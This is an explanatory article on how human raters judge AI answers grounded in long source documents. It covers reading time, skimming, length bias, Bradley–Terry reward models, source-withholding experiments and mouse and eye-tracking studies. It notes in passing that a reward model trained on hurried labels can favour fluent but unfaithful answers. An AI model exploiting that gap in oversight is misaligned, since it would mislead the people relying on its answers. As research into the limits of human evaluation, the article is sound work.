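# How human raters judge answers grounded in source material too long to read

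## The rating task and how much reading it demands

Developers of AI language models depend on people to tell them which outputs are good. Often, a rater (many studies say annotator, labeler or evaluator) reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect these picks in bulk and use them to rank competing systems and train new models.

Raters can settle some questions from taste or general knowledge. Other questions concern grounded answers, which are summaries, replies and research reports whose claims should rest on a particular document or collection of documents, the source. To judge a grounded answer properly, a rater must know what the source contains, but the source may be a court file, an audit or a novel, and raters often have no time to read it in full. A verdict from a rater who skimmed the source normally counts for as much as one from a rater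 who read every page.

### One comparison from start to finish

In an invented example, the source is a 7,500-word government audit of a shipbuilding program, and the question is why the program went over budget. Answer A gives late design changes as the reason, in two plain sentences. Answer B gives steel prices, in four tidy paragraphs with figures. The audit attributes the overrun to design changes in one paragraph about two-thirds of the way through, and mentions steel only to note that a fixed-price contract covered it. The rater reads the question and both answers, looks through as much of the audit as they have time and patience for, and chooses A or B. If the rater chooses B, the developer records a preference label for B. The label doesn't show how much of the audit the rater read, or whether they chose B for its figures, its layout or its explanation.

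Rating tasks vary in format. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts at an average of $31 an hour and gave them computer science questions, each with three cited reports by different AI systems. The experts read the reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by their own preference, with ties allowed. Each three-way comparison took 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $25, and agreement between raters judging the same item was 55%. Most of the time presumably went on the reports themselves, because the experts checked citations in a separate exercise, each picking five to eight central claims and comparing them with the cited evidence. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three raters, each with at least a master's degree, read a query and its context, compared two reports dimension by dimension, and then gave an overall preference, at a cost of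 about $28 per item.

### What a rater can judge without the source

An overall preference combines qualities that take very different amounts of work to judge. Faithfulness is the degree to which every claim in an answer is stated in the source or follows from it. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict version, which counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source or if the source does not state, heavily imply or logically entail it. Under that rule, a true claim can be unfaithful because the writer got it from somewhere else. A well-informed rater who relies on memory will accept such a claim, and when the source is a new novel or a confidential file, the rater has no relevant memory to rely on.

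Coverage is the share of the source's important points that the answer includes. Omissions are hard to judge because nothing in the answer points to them. A summary of a contract that skips the termination clause reads just as smoothly as one that includes it. Hwang and colleagues asked their experts whether a report covered all the aspects they expected. That question suits an expert judging a report on a research field, but it works less well for a summary of a single document, whose purpose is often to tell readers things they had no reason to expect.

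Raters can judge fluency without the source. They can also judge relevance to the question, which the same experts did by ticking off-topic paragraphs as they read, and they can catch an answer that contradicts itself or gives an impossible percentage. A rater who never opens the source can therefore still form an opinion about real qualities of the answer and submit it as a rating. Such opinions may even provide some evidence of faithfulness, since a system that writes well may also be good at interpreting the source. How strongly the two abilities are correlated is an empirical question, and the correlation could weaken once developers start training models to win these comparisons.

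### From choices to scores

To turn choices into numbers, researchers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer, or each system, gets a score *r*, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score does not change the percentages.

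An analyst ranks systems by finding the set of scores, one per system, that best fits all the recorded choices. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of individual raters' quirks, which is partly why Hwang and colleagues conclude that preference rankings are better suited to comparing whole systems than to judging single answers. But averaging cannot remove a bias that raters share. If most of them favor longer answers more than the content justifies, a tendency called length bias, collecting more labels will only make the biased ranking more precise.

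For training, the score has to be computed from the text itself. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to take a language model whose last layer scores every possible next word and replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. The model is then trained on pairs of answers with preference labels to reduce −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the formula above gives to the rater's choice. Each adjustment is large when the model ranked the pair wrongly and small when it ranked the pair correctly. Developers then train a second model to write answers that score highly. Any feature of an answer that reliably swayed the raters can raise its score, even if the feature has nothing to do with the source.

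### The reading load

The reading load of a rating task is the amount of text a rater would have to read to do it properly. It is easy to estimate for documents of known length. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults fall between 175 and 300 for non-fiction and between 200 and 320 for fiction. Krishna and colleagues list the average lengths of documents in the standard collections for testing summarizing systems. Dividing those lengths by reading speed gives the times below.

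| Source | Words in source | Words in summary | Minutes to read source | Range for most adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 3,092 | 205 | 13 | 10–18 |
| SQuALITY (science fiction stories) | 5,194 | 227 | 20 | 16–26 |
| GovReport (government reports) | 7,551 | 547 | 32 | 25–43 |
| A non-fiction book | 100,000 | – | 420 (7 hours) | 333–571 |

The summaries take a minute or two to read. In these collections, the source is 14 to 23 times as long as the summary, so nearly all the work of rating honestly is reading the source, and a rater can skip that without anyone noticing.

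These times are probably low. They assume one reading at an ordinary pace, without rereading to check a claim, and people reading English as a second language are slower. Brysbaert also describes an older scheme by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, who thought readers change speed according to purpose: 200 words a minute to learn a text for a multiple-choice test, 300 for normal reading, 450 to skim for ideas and 650 to scan for particular words. Careful rating is most like learning, and at that speed the average government report takes 38 minutes, while even scanning it takes 12. Carver's figure for normal reading is well above Brysbaert's average, so his other speeds may also be too high.

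For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) wanted ratings of AI summaries of 26 novels, which averaged about 90,000 words (121,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process). They judged it infeasible to pay people to read the books, so they hired 14 people who had already read them for pleasure. Even so, checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

Other researchers have skipped human evaluation. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested systems on long summaries, and in 119 of them (73%), no human raters judged the long summaries. In 20 of the papers, researchers described such evaluation as slow, hard or expensive, mainly because the texts were long.

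People answering questions about long documents spend too little time to have read them in full. In *LongBench v2* (2024), experts spent a median of 9.5 minutes on questions about government reports with a typical length of 20k, and got half of them right. Whether that length is in words or tokens, a full reading would take more than an hour. The experts were allowed to give up after 15 minutes, so the median reflects that rule as well as their own choices. Expertise in the subject does not replace reading either. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checking claims from research reports in their own specialties reached only 60.8% accuracy.

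### Stopping early

A rater who cannot read everything has to stop somewhere. In 1956 Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, used the word satisficing for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991, arguing that respondents are more likely to settle for a passable answer when the question is hard and their motivation is low. Long-document rating fits that description rather well. The pay structure does not help. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats preference labeling as a moral hazard problem, in which the rater has to make the effort and the company cannot directly see the quality it is paying for. Skimming, keyword search and going by appearance are all forms of satisficing, because they let raters reach a judgment without the reading it calls for.

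People tend to mistake the ease of taking in information, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed this in 1999 with one-line statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colors that stood out more or less clearly from the background. Readers judged the more legible statements true somewhat more often. The color of one sentence is very different from the prose of a research report, but the same tendency could make a clear, well-organized answer seem better supported than it is.

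An illustrative calculation shows how these pressures could combine. Suppose a rater judges two answers about a story of 5,194 words, the SQuALITY average. One answer is faithful, and the other contains a single error, which one passage of the story contradicts. The rater has three minutes for the source and reads 238 words a minute, so they read 714 words, or 14% of the story (15% at the faster speed for fiction). They start at a random place and notice 90% of the errors that the passages they read would expose. The error detection rate, the share of errors that the rater marks as wrong, is 0.14 × 0.90, or 12.6%.

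Suppose also that a rater who spots the error always picks the faithful answer, and that a rater who misses it goes by appearance, on which the flawed answer wins 60% of the time. With *d* for the detection rate, the chance that the faithful answer wins is

$$P(\text{faithful chosen}) = d + (1-d)\times 0.40$$

The faithful answer wins about 48% of the time at *d* = 0.126. After a full reading, which takes 22 minutes, *d* is 0.90 and the faithful answer wins 94% of the time. The rater would need to read for about four minutes just to raise the faithful answer's chance of winning to 50%.

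In Bradley–Terry terms, the careful labels give the faithful answer a lead of 2.75 points, while the hurried labels put it 0.10 points behind. A reward model that fitted the hurried labels perfectly would therefore score the flawed answer slightly higher. Hiring more hurried raters would not change that. If ten of them started at independent random places, there would be a 74% chance that at least one came across the error, but each vote would still favor the faithful answer only 48% of the time. Because the raters' notes would be far more useful than their votes, one attraction of claim-level rating is that raters judge each small claim separately and someone averages the results. Krishna and colleagues found that this method also brought raters closer to agreement.

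The weakest assumption in the example is that the rater reads at random. People with a claim to check will search for it, which can be quick. In *Ref-Long* (2025), two doctoral students did 50 reference-finding tasks on inputs of 24,000 tokens, which would take well over an hour to read. They averaged 124 seconds a task, and on 42 of the 50 tasks both gave the same correct answer. A rater in the shipbuilding case who searched the audit for "steel" would have found the fixed-price contract within a minute.

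Search works best when the answer and the source use the same words and one passage settles the matter. Many errors don't meet these conditions. Among 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed, about half needed indirect reasoning to refute, while the book directly contradicted 37%. One summary said that a character's mother discovered the theft of a manuscript and confronted the thief, and the rater objected that she never does. Looking up every appearance of the mother's name wouldn't prove this, because the scene might call her something else, or someone might recount it later. One good passage is enough to support a claim, but showing that a claim has no support means searching the whole source. Checking coverage is hard for the same reason, since a rater can't search for a missing topic they haven't thought of.

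Raters under time pressure are most prone to overreliance, or accepting a wrong AI output, when they judge these unsupported claims. If a search finds nothing, the rater can't easily tell whether the claim is false or the search term was badly chosen, and it is quickest to assume the answer is right.

### Developers on labeling long documents

Companies that train models to handle long documents report the same problem with reading time. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), Meta's researchers described human labels in general as cumbersome and expensive, and had a model generate its own long training examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) called it "largely impractical" to have people annotate long examples, because reading them is so tedious and slow. Meta instead relied mostly on material that earlier versions of the model had written. For preference training,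 it used only short texts, and saw no harm to performance on long ones as long as the model was already good at them.

Alibaba made a similar choice for models that accept a million tokens. In *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe human annotation of long tasks as potentially "expensive and unreliable", and their preference pairs were at most 8,192 tokens long, about 6,000 words. Training on these pairs raised the smallest model's score on a long-document chat test from 7.32 to 8.08, which is some evidence that preferences learned on short texts carry over to long ones. But the test gives only a single overall score, so the gain could have come from style as easily as from faithfulness.

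An Alibaba laboratory's report on a later model, *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), states that annotators struggle both to write demanding questions and to verify answers exhaustively once the text passes 32,000 tokens, or about 100 minutes of reading. In *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of writing test questions with reference answers: people alone, models alone, and people checking models' drafts. They used 50 documents from a collection whose texts range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The time people needed on their own rose steeply with length, and their answers were the least often correct of the three because they left things out. Writing a reference answer is harder than choosing between two finished ones, so the result does not transfer directly to rating, but the omissions are what one would expect if people had lost track of a long text.

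Models now write most of the training data for long documents, and the data is not especially faithful. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) used an automated analyzer on samples from seven widely used datasets and found that 23.3% of the reasoning steps in the answers lacked support from the evidence or earlier steps given for them. The answers drew on 12.1% of the document on average, and when a document was ten times as long, they used only about 40% more evidence.

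Preference labels can come from models too. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), one model reads the source and both candidate answers, then ranks the answers. This produced more than 100,000 labeled pairs for summarization alone. People then check a second model, which scores the trained systems. Two of the paper's authors each labeled the same 50 comparisons per task, and this second model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. A check of this kind is only as good as the reading behind the human labels, and when the sources are long, the labelers have as much to read as any other rater.

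## Experiments that withhold the source or limit reading time

Researchers can test how much a rating depends on the source by withholding the source, or most of the time for reading it, and seeing whether the rating changes. If raters give similar scores without the source, they may have made little use of it when they had it, or good answers may be recognizable without it. The best-known experiment of this kind does not fully separate these two explanations.

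### News summaries scored without the article

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories that are typically several hundred words long. Twelve automatic systems had summarized each article. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored each summary from 1 to 5, rating all the summaries of an article together.

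In the source-free condition, the workers saw only the summaries. They were told to imagine that each one summarized a longer news article and to say how good it seemed. In the source-based condition, they also had the article and scored how well the summary captured its key points. The same pool of workers did both tasks.

Each system's average score in each condition comes from 300 ratings. Across the 12 systems, the source-free and source-based averages correlated at 0.926, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Average summary length correlated with the source-free score at 0.833 and with the source-based score at 0.875.

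Liu and colleagues also collected two kinds of score that compare a system's summary with the short human-written summary published with each article. For the first, workers rated how similar the two summaries were in content. For the second, the researchers split the human-written summary into single facts, and workers marked which of them the system's summary contained. A formula then penalized system summaries that were longer than the human-written one.

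| What workers compared the summary with | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation with source-free scores | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source-free) | 0.35 | – | 0.83 |
| The article (source-based) | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| A human-written summary | 0.27 | −0.06 | −0.55 |
| Single facts from a human-written summary | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.30 |

Alpha measures agreement between raters. It equals 1 when they always match and 0 when they match no more often than they would by chance. The 0.76 comes from the researchers' whole collection of fact-matching judgments, which is much larger than 100 articles.

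The researchers then looked at four raters who had each scored about 20 examples. On average, a rater's scores without the source article correlated at 0.404 with the same rater's scores with the article. Other raters' scores with the article correlated with that rater's at only 0.188. A rater's score for a summary with the article was therefore easier to predict from their own score without it than from other raters' scores with it.

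### Whether the raters ignored the article

These numbers could mean that the raters hardly looked at the article. There were only twelve systems, but that alone doesn't explain the results. If the systems were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval around 0.926 would be about 0.75 to 0.98, and the intervals for length would start at 0.50 and 0.60.

A better objection is that averages over 300 ratings hide what happens with single summaries. At that level the two conditions correlated at only 0.526. However, low agreement between raters limits how high this figure could go. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of three raters from alpha:

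$$\text{reliability} = \frac{3\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

This gives about 0.61 for the source-free scores and 0.46 for the source-based ones. Two measures with that much noise would correlate at about √(0.61 × 0.46), or 0.53, even if they measured the same thing. The observed correlation of 0.526 is almost that high. The calculation is rough and assumes that the errors in the two conditions are unrelated. If some workers scored the same summary in both conditions, their personal tastes would have raised the correlation.

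Personal taste may also explain the difference between 0.404 and 0.188, since a careful reader who likes detail will favor detailed summaries with or without the article. Four raters are too few to settle much, and the scores of the others were noisy. But the 0.188 is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the article strongly shaped the scores. All the raters had the same article, and reading it should have brought them closer together, yet agreement was lower with the article than without it. Raters might have read different parts, or read everything and disagreed about which points were key.

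The best defense of the raters is that the summaries they preferred without seeing the article really were better, because longer summaries have room for more of the story. Among these 12 systems, the one with the longest summaries (78 words on average) included 44% of the facts in the human-written summaries, while the one with the shortest (56 words) included 36%. Across all 12, the correlation between length and the share of facts included, before any penalty for length, is about 0.76, calculated from Liu and colleagues' published averages. A rater who read every article closely and wanted good coverage would therefore also have tended to prefer the longer summaries. Later studies use regressions to try to separate length from content.

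In a smaller comparison in the same paper, length did not fully explain the ratings. Summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, and BART, an older summarizer, both averaged 69.5 words. Raters gave GPT-3 3.72 and BART 3.58 without the article, and 3.76 and 3.52 with it. GPT-3 scored highest and the human-written summaries lowest in both conditions, even though GPT-3's summaries contained only 27% of the facts in the human-written ones, against 37% for BART's.

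One of the articles was about a soccer match in which a goalkeeper collided with a Chelsea player, Oscar. GPT-3's summary didn't name the goalkeeper or mention that Oscar went off at half-time, but it included what television pundits thought of the referee's decision. When raters had the article, they gave this summary 4.00 and gave a competing summary 3.33, although the competing summary contained more than twice as many of the facts in the human-written summary. Their preference was a mistake only if the human-written summary contained the right facts, and nobody established that it did.

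The raters probably had time to read. Liu and colleagues paid $1 to $3 per task, aiming for $12 an hour, which implies 5 to 15 minutes per task. Twelve summaries came to about 800 words, which take a little over three minutes to read, and an article would take a few minutes more. Providing the article made little visible difference to the scores, even though it was quick to read. That is discouraging for longer sources, but the experiment doesn't show how many raters opened and read the article.

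The experiment also provides little evidence about how well raters judge faithfulness without the source. Raters were asked about key points, not errors, and some of the systems copied sentences from the article, which leaves few errors to find. Raters who haven't seen the source may rank two accurate summaries quite well, but their judgments could be useless when one summary contains a plausible falsehood. Testing that requires questions with known answers.

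### Forty seconds with a story

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test with four-option questions about passages of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. Workers first read the question and the options for as long as they liked. They then pressed a button to reveal the passage and had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. The passage then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to answer. A correct answer earned a 20-cent bonus.

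A person reading 238 words a minute gets through about 160 words in 40 seconds, or roughly 4% of an average passage. The timed workers got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Workers from the same pool who read the whole passage without a time limit agreed with the final answer key 91.2% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because the key was based on their own majority vote and the question writer's answer. On a separate sample of 367 questions, the majority answer of three new readers was right 93.5% of the time.

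The timed workers were trying, since they got 83.8% on check questions that the researchers had designed to be answerable by quick search, such as who spoke a particular line. They also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the question writers earned bonuses for questions the workers got wrong. Professional raters, who do this work every day, may therefore be better at skimming than these newcomers were.

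Some of the 48.2% may not have come from the passage. A language model that Pang and colleagues trained on similar questions scored 43.3% using only the wording of the questions and options. Nobody tested people this way, so it is unclear how much the 40 seconds with the passage added to what they could have guessed from the questions and options.

The researchers labeled a question hard if most of the five workers who answered it under a time limit got it wrong, which was true of half the questions. "Why" and "how" questions were no more likely than others to be hard. Untimed readers said that 26.1% of hard questions and 21.7% of easy ones needed at least a third of the passage, but they agreed poorly with each other about this. The kind of text mattered more, as 55% of questions about fiction were hard, compared with 40% for magazine articles and 26% for a small group of other non-fiction.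 Choosing the option with the most words in common with the passage gave the correct answer only 26.6% of the time.

This is a problem for any plan to let raters skim when a claim looks easy and read when it looks difficult, because they would have trouble telling the two apart. Untimed readers scored 97.0% on the easy questions and 89.1% on the hard ones, so most of the difficulty that timed workers had with the hard questions disappeared once people read the passage.

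Raters usually get more than the 40 seconds allowed in this test. In a 2024 training experiment, for example, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave theirs three minutes. But a rater judging a summary must check many claims instead of one, and has no list of four options guaranteed to include the correct answer.

### Fifteen minutes with a much longer document

The sources in *LongBench v2* are far longer, with a median of 54,000 words, which would take almost four hours to read. Its 24 experts could search within the files and could give up on a question after 15 minutes, which they did on 8% of the 503 questions. Each question again had four options, and the experts got 53.7% right. Bad questions explain little of the shortfall, since the researchers found 68 of a sample of 70 completely correct.

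However, the researchers selected the questions to resist skimming. If an expert answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer for revision. Writers also earned a bonus for questions that an expert could not solve within ten minutes and that most of the screening models got wrong. The 53.7% is therefore probably lower than experts would score on a natural mix of questions. The study also had no group with unlimited time, so nobody knows how much of the loss came from the time limit.

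Accuracy was 47.2% for sources under 32,000 words, 59.1% for those between 32,000 and 128,000, and 53.7% for longer ones, so it didn't fall steadily with length. The comparison is hard to interpret because the types of question differed between these groups. Accuracy varied more by task. Experts got 79% right on questions about long dialogue records, 55% on questions about a single document, and 36% on questions that drew on several documents. They scored 22% on sets of government reports and 22% on sets of academic papers, slightly worse than guessing. Someone rating a cited research report faces much the same difficulty, because the evidence is spread over many sources.

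The experts also stopped well before 15 minutes. Their median time was 6.1 minutes on questions about several documents and 8.9 minutes on questions about a single document. They earned 25 yuan (about $3.50) per question whether or not they answered correctly, though they could lose their pay if they repeatedly failed random checks. Giving them a reason to use the time they had would probably have helped more than a longer time limit.

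### Time limits that did little harm

The strongest contrary evidence comes from research on search engines, where people judge whether a document is relevant to a topic. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reports that time limits improved the quality of these judgments, which were best at 25 to 30 seconds per document. According to Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, the experiments used documents from a standard test collection, mostly news reports, which experts had already sorted into four levels of relevance.

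In the first experiment, workers in the United States and India judged documents with no time limit. The median time was 13 seconds, and the time workers spent did not correlate with document length. In the second, each worker had 30 seconds for the first two documents, 15 for the next two, then 7, then 3. For the American workers, with five workers' answers combined, chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. The low figure at 30 seconds probably reflects inexperience, since those documents always came first.

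A third experiment removed that problem by keeping the time limit constant and reusing the documents from the first. Agreement was 0.50 with a 15-second limit and 0.48 with a 30-second limit. Without a limit, it had been 0.50 for the American workers and 0.47 for the Indian workers. These results support the claim that limits do no harm, but the improvement looks slight.

The workers without a time limit were also skimming, and a 15-second limit doesn't affect someone who would have stopped after 13 seconds. The experiment compared quick judgments with slightly quicker ones, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened if the workers had read every document to the end.

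*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) reports a similar result. Participants had 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge whether each document was relevant to a topic, such as black bear attacks or railway accidents. The time limit made no significant difference to the quality of their judgments. They saw some documents in full and others only as a paragraph that an algorithm had chosen as the most relevant. Their judgments were as good with excerpts as with full documents, and in most cases better, so withholding most of a source can evidently help if raters still see the right part.

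Raters can often judge relevance after reading only part of a document. The subject of a news report is usually obvious from the first paragraph, and one good passage can prove that a document is relevant. But a rater who finds no support for a claim in one passage still has to check the others before concluding that the claim is unsupported.

### Listening instead of reading

Raters can easily skim text, but not a recording they must play to the end. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from real conversations with language models, each with two competing answers. One group of raters read the answers, and another heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. The listeners had to play each answer in full before replaying or skipping. Of 106 recruits, 94 passed an attention check and stayed in the analysis, which gave about nine ratings per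 answer in each group. Listeners took 136 seconds per comparison, and readers took 79.

For the same increase in answer length, ratings rose by 4.92 points out of 100 among readers and 3.52 among listeners, who could not skip ahead. This difference fits the idea that part of length bias comes from people crediting long answers without reading all of them. But the estimate of the difference is imprecise (p = 0.045), and about 70% of the effect remained among listeners. Some of that remaining effect may be deserved, because a longer answer can be more helpful.

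Judged by average rating, the two groups preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Many of the pairs were close, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only the clearer wins. The listeners' choices still may not show what the readers would have chosen if they had paid more attention, because speech does more than prevent skimming. A listener can't see how long an answer is, can't easily compare two sentences, and may be reacting to the voice. The raters also had only the answers and the earlier conversation, with no long source to check, so the experiment doesn't test how people verify answers.

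### Varying only the length of the source

None of these experiments kept the question and the two answers fixed, changed only the length of the source, and recorded which answer raters preferred. It is therefore hard to say how quickly ratings get worse as documents grow. Studies of judging time give a hint, but their findings conflict. *Hear Me Out* (2023), a paper on spoken relevance judgments, cites two studies that found no significant link between judging time and document length, and a third in which people took about 10 seconds for a 100-word document and about 25 seconds for a 1,000-word one. The second pace is 2,400 words a minute, ten times the average reading speed, so those people cannot have read most of the longer documents.

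The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could take a short report, write one faithful answer and one with a single error, and then lengthen the report with genuine material that doesn't affect either answer. The earlier illustration, in which a rater has three minutes and starts reading at a random place, gives a rough idea of what to expect:

| Source length in words | Share read in three minutes | Chance that the faithful answer wins |
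|---|---|---|
| 700 | 100% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 36% | 59% |
| 5,194 | 14% | 48% |
| 20,000 | 4% | 42% |

On these assumptions, most of the decline in how often raters choose the faithful answer happens before the source reaches 5,000 words, a length many people would still call manageable. Raters who search well would do better, and their rate would stay high as the source grew. Raters who ignore the source would choose the faithful answer 40% of the time at every length. To tell whether a long document helped raters at all, the researchers would also need a group that scores the same pairs of answers without the source.

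## Recordings of how raters read and the shortcuts they take

None of those experiments recorded where raters looked, but a few researchers have tracked people's eyes or cursors while they compared two answers. Their recordings all involve short answers with no source document, so they show how raters behave when there is little to read.

### Mouse tracking

Researchers usually study reading with eye tracking, in which a camera follows the reader's gaze and software works out which words the eyes paused on and for how long. Accurate trackers are expensive, and people generally have to come to a laboratory to use one. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues describe a cheaper method in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024). The text is blurry except for a small area around the tip of the cursor, so people have to move the mouse along the lines to read. Software turns the cursor's path into a reading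 time for each word. Readers can still skip words or go back.

These reading times correlated well with eye-tracking data that other researchers had already collected for the same texts, and better than times from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to bring up each new word. But cursor movements differ somewhat from eye movements. Participants sometimes paused on single words and sometimes swept steadily along the line, slowing where the text was difficult. A sweeping cursor can uncover a word that the reader doesn't take in.

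### What raters read and skipped

The method was designed for psychology experiments in which people read a sentence or two. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) applies it to preference labels in a dataset called PreferRead. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from a public Anthropic collection, each with two competing answers. They recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to choose the more helpful answer. Each person judged ten pairs for $3, and three people judged each pair. The researchers told them to read as normally as possible, and to read both answers carefully.

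They had to read only 356 words on average, counting the conversation and both answers, which would take about a minute and a half at Brysbaert's average reading speed. The longest item was 825 words, because the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the collection.

Even so, raters often didn't finish the answers. They skipped few words near the beginning and more as the answer went on. On average, they skipped 21.7 words of the answer they rejected and 15.6 of the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it. But raters might also reject an answer because they never reached its best part.

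In 54% of trials, the rater went back to a section (the conversation or one of the answers) after leaving it. Raters went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the conversation in 26% and to the rejected answer in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. The researchers interpret this as a final check on a decision already made, but the recordings show only the order of reading, and some raters may have decided during the second look. If it is a final check, it wouldn't help much with faithfulness, because a rater who re-reads only the chosen answer may notice that it contradicts itself but not that it contradicts the source.

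### Reading and agreement

Agreement between the three raters was low, with an alpha of 0.25, close to the 0.22 that Liu and colleagues found for news summaries rated with the article. Raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds a word compared with 315) and moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 times compared with 2.42). Going back to a section was more common among raters who agreed, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. The most likely explanation is that close calls cause both hesitation and disagreement. If so, slow ratings indicate hard items at least as much as careful raters.

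The share of words covered was almost the same in both groups, 58% for raters who agreed and 57% for those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the labels. But they measured quality here by agreement, and the items had no known right answers, so three raters who all skip the last paragraph can agree and still miss the same mistake.

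Raters also reached the same verdict after dwelling on mostly different words. Two raters who agreed had both dwelt on only 16% of the words that at least one of them had dwelt on. The overlap was 13% for raters who disagreed, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the mismatch is probably noise from the cursor.

The blurred screen affects how people read. The recorded speeds come to about 180 to 190 words a minute, well below the usual reading speed of 238, and some pilot participants complained that the mouse slowed them down. Raters also cannot scan a blurred answer for a name or number. PreferRead may therefore understate how much people skim on an ordinary screen.

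### Eye trackers and webcams

Eye tracking can record reading without blurring the text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory, all with at least a master's degree. Each person judged 30 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations for training chatbots, and could skip questions they felt unqualified to judge. The answers averaged 58 words, and the readers' eyes did not pause on 51% of the words. Skilled readers usually skip about a third, mostly short words, so these readers were probably skimming a little. The tracker, which recorded eye position 60 times a second, may also have missed some pauses or matched them to the wrong word.

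All three readers judged 326 pairs, and they agreed unanimously on 107. Coin flips would have produced about 82 unanimous pairs. The readers were well educated and had a little over 100 words to compare, so a heavy reading load can't be the only reason raters disagree. Some of the disagreement over long documents would presumably remain if everyone read every page.

Rejected answers got slightly more reading time per word than preferred ones. This seems to conflict with PreferRead, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original collection, not from the people whose eyes they tracked. The preferred answers were also longer, so a reader who spent about the same time on both answers would spend less on each word of the preferred one.

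For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded Mechanical Turk workers at their own computers, using webcams to estimate gaze. The workers asked their own questions about topics from Wikipedia and judged answers by models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer the answer, the larger the share of their time they spent on its early part. Individuals varied a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, others read to a certain point and went back, and some barely read the answer at all.

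Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below the researchers' minimum for either time spent looking at the answers or the share of the text viewed. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so some of them may have read carefully. After also checking workers' summaries of their conversations, the researchers removed 24 workers.

The same recordings show why mouse tracking needs the blur. The text in this study was sharp, and on short answers the cursor's position was only weakly related to where people were looking. On longer answers the cursor and gaze moved together, because people had to put the cursor in the text box to scroll. A company that logs ordinary cursor movements would therefore learn something about how its raters read long answers, but little about how they read short ones.

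Chang and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used the gaze and mouse recordings, along with simple facts such as answer length, was right 64% of the time. It was more likely to predict that a worker would prefer an answer if the worker had read further into it. People may read further because they already like an answer, so this does not show that reading further makes them like it.

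### How long a judgment takes

Professional raters judge short material quickly. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) logged 32 annotators from an in-house professional team as they judged pairs of answers in conversations of three to five turns. The median judgment took 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 for harmlessness, and the means were just under a minute.

At average speed, a person reads about 186 words in 47 seconds. The conversations came from the same Anthropic collection as those in PreferRead, which averaged 356 words. If the lengths were similar, the typical annotator had time to read about half the text. The share may be higher, because the researchers removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which could include time spent reading a long passage without touching the mouse.

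The annotators later watched a replay of each session and explained their reasoning aloud. The explanations took a median of 210 seconds for helpfulness and 281 for harmlessness, four to six times as long as the decisions. He and colleagues acknowledge that annotators giving such explanations may partly be rationalizing their choices after the fact. A developer who asks raters to justify their labels may therefore get good reasons that played no part in the choice, and can't tell from those reasons how much the rater read.

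Nobody has shown that raters work this fast with long sources, and the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study took far longer to compare research reports. But a rater who spent 47 seconds on an average government report would have time to read only about 2.5% of it.

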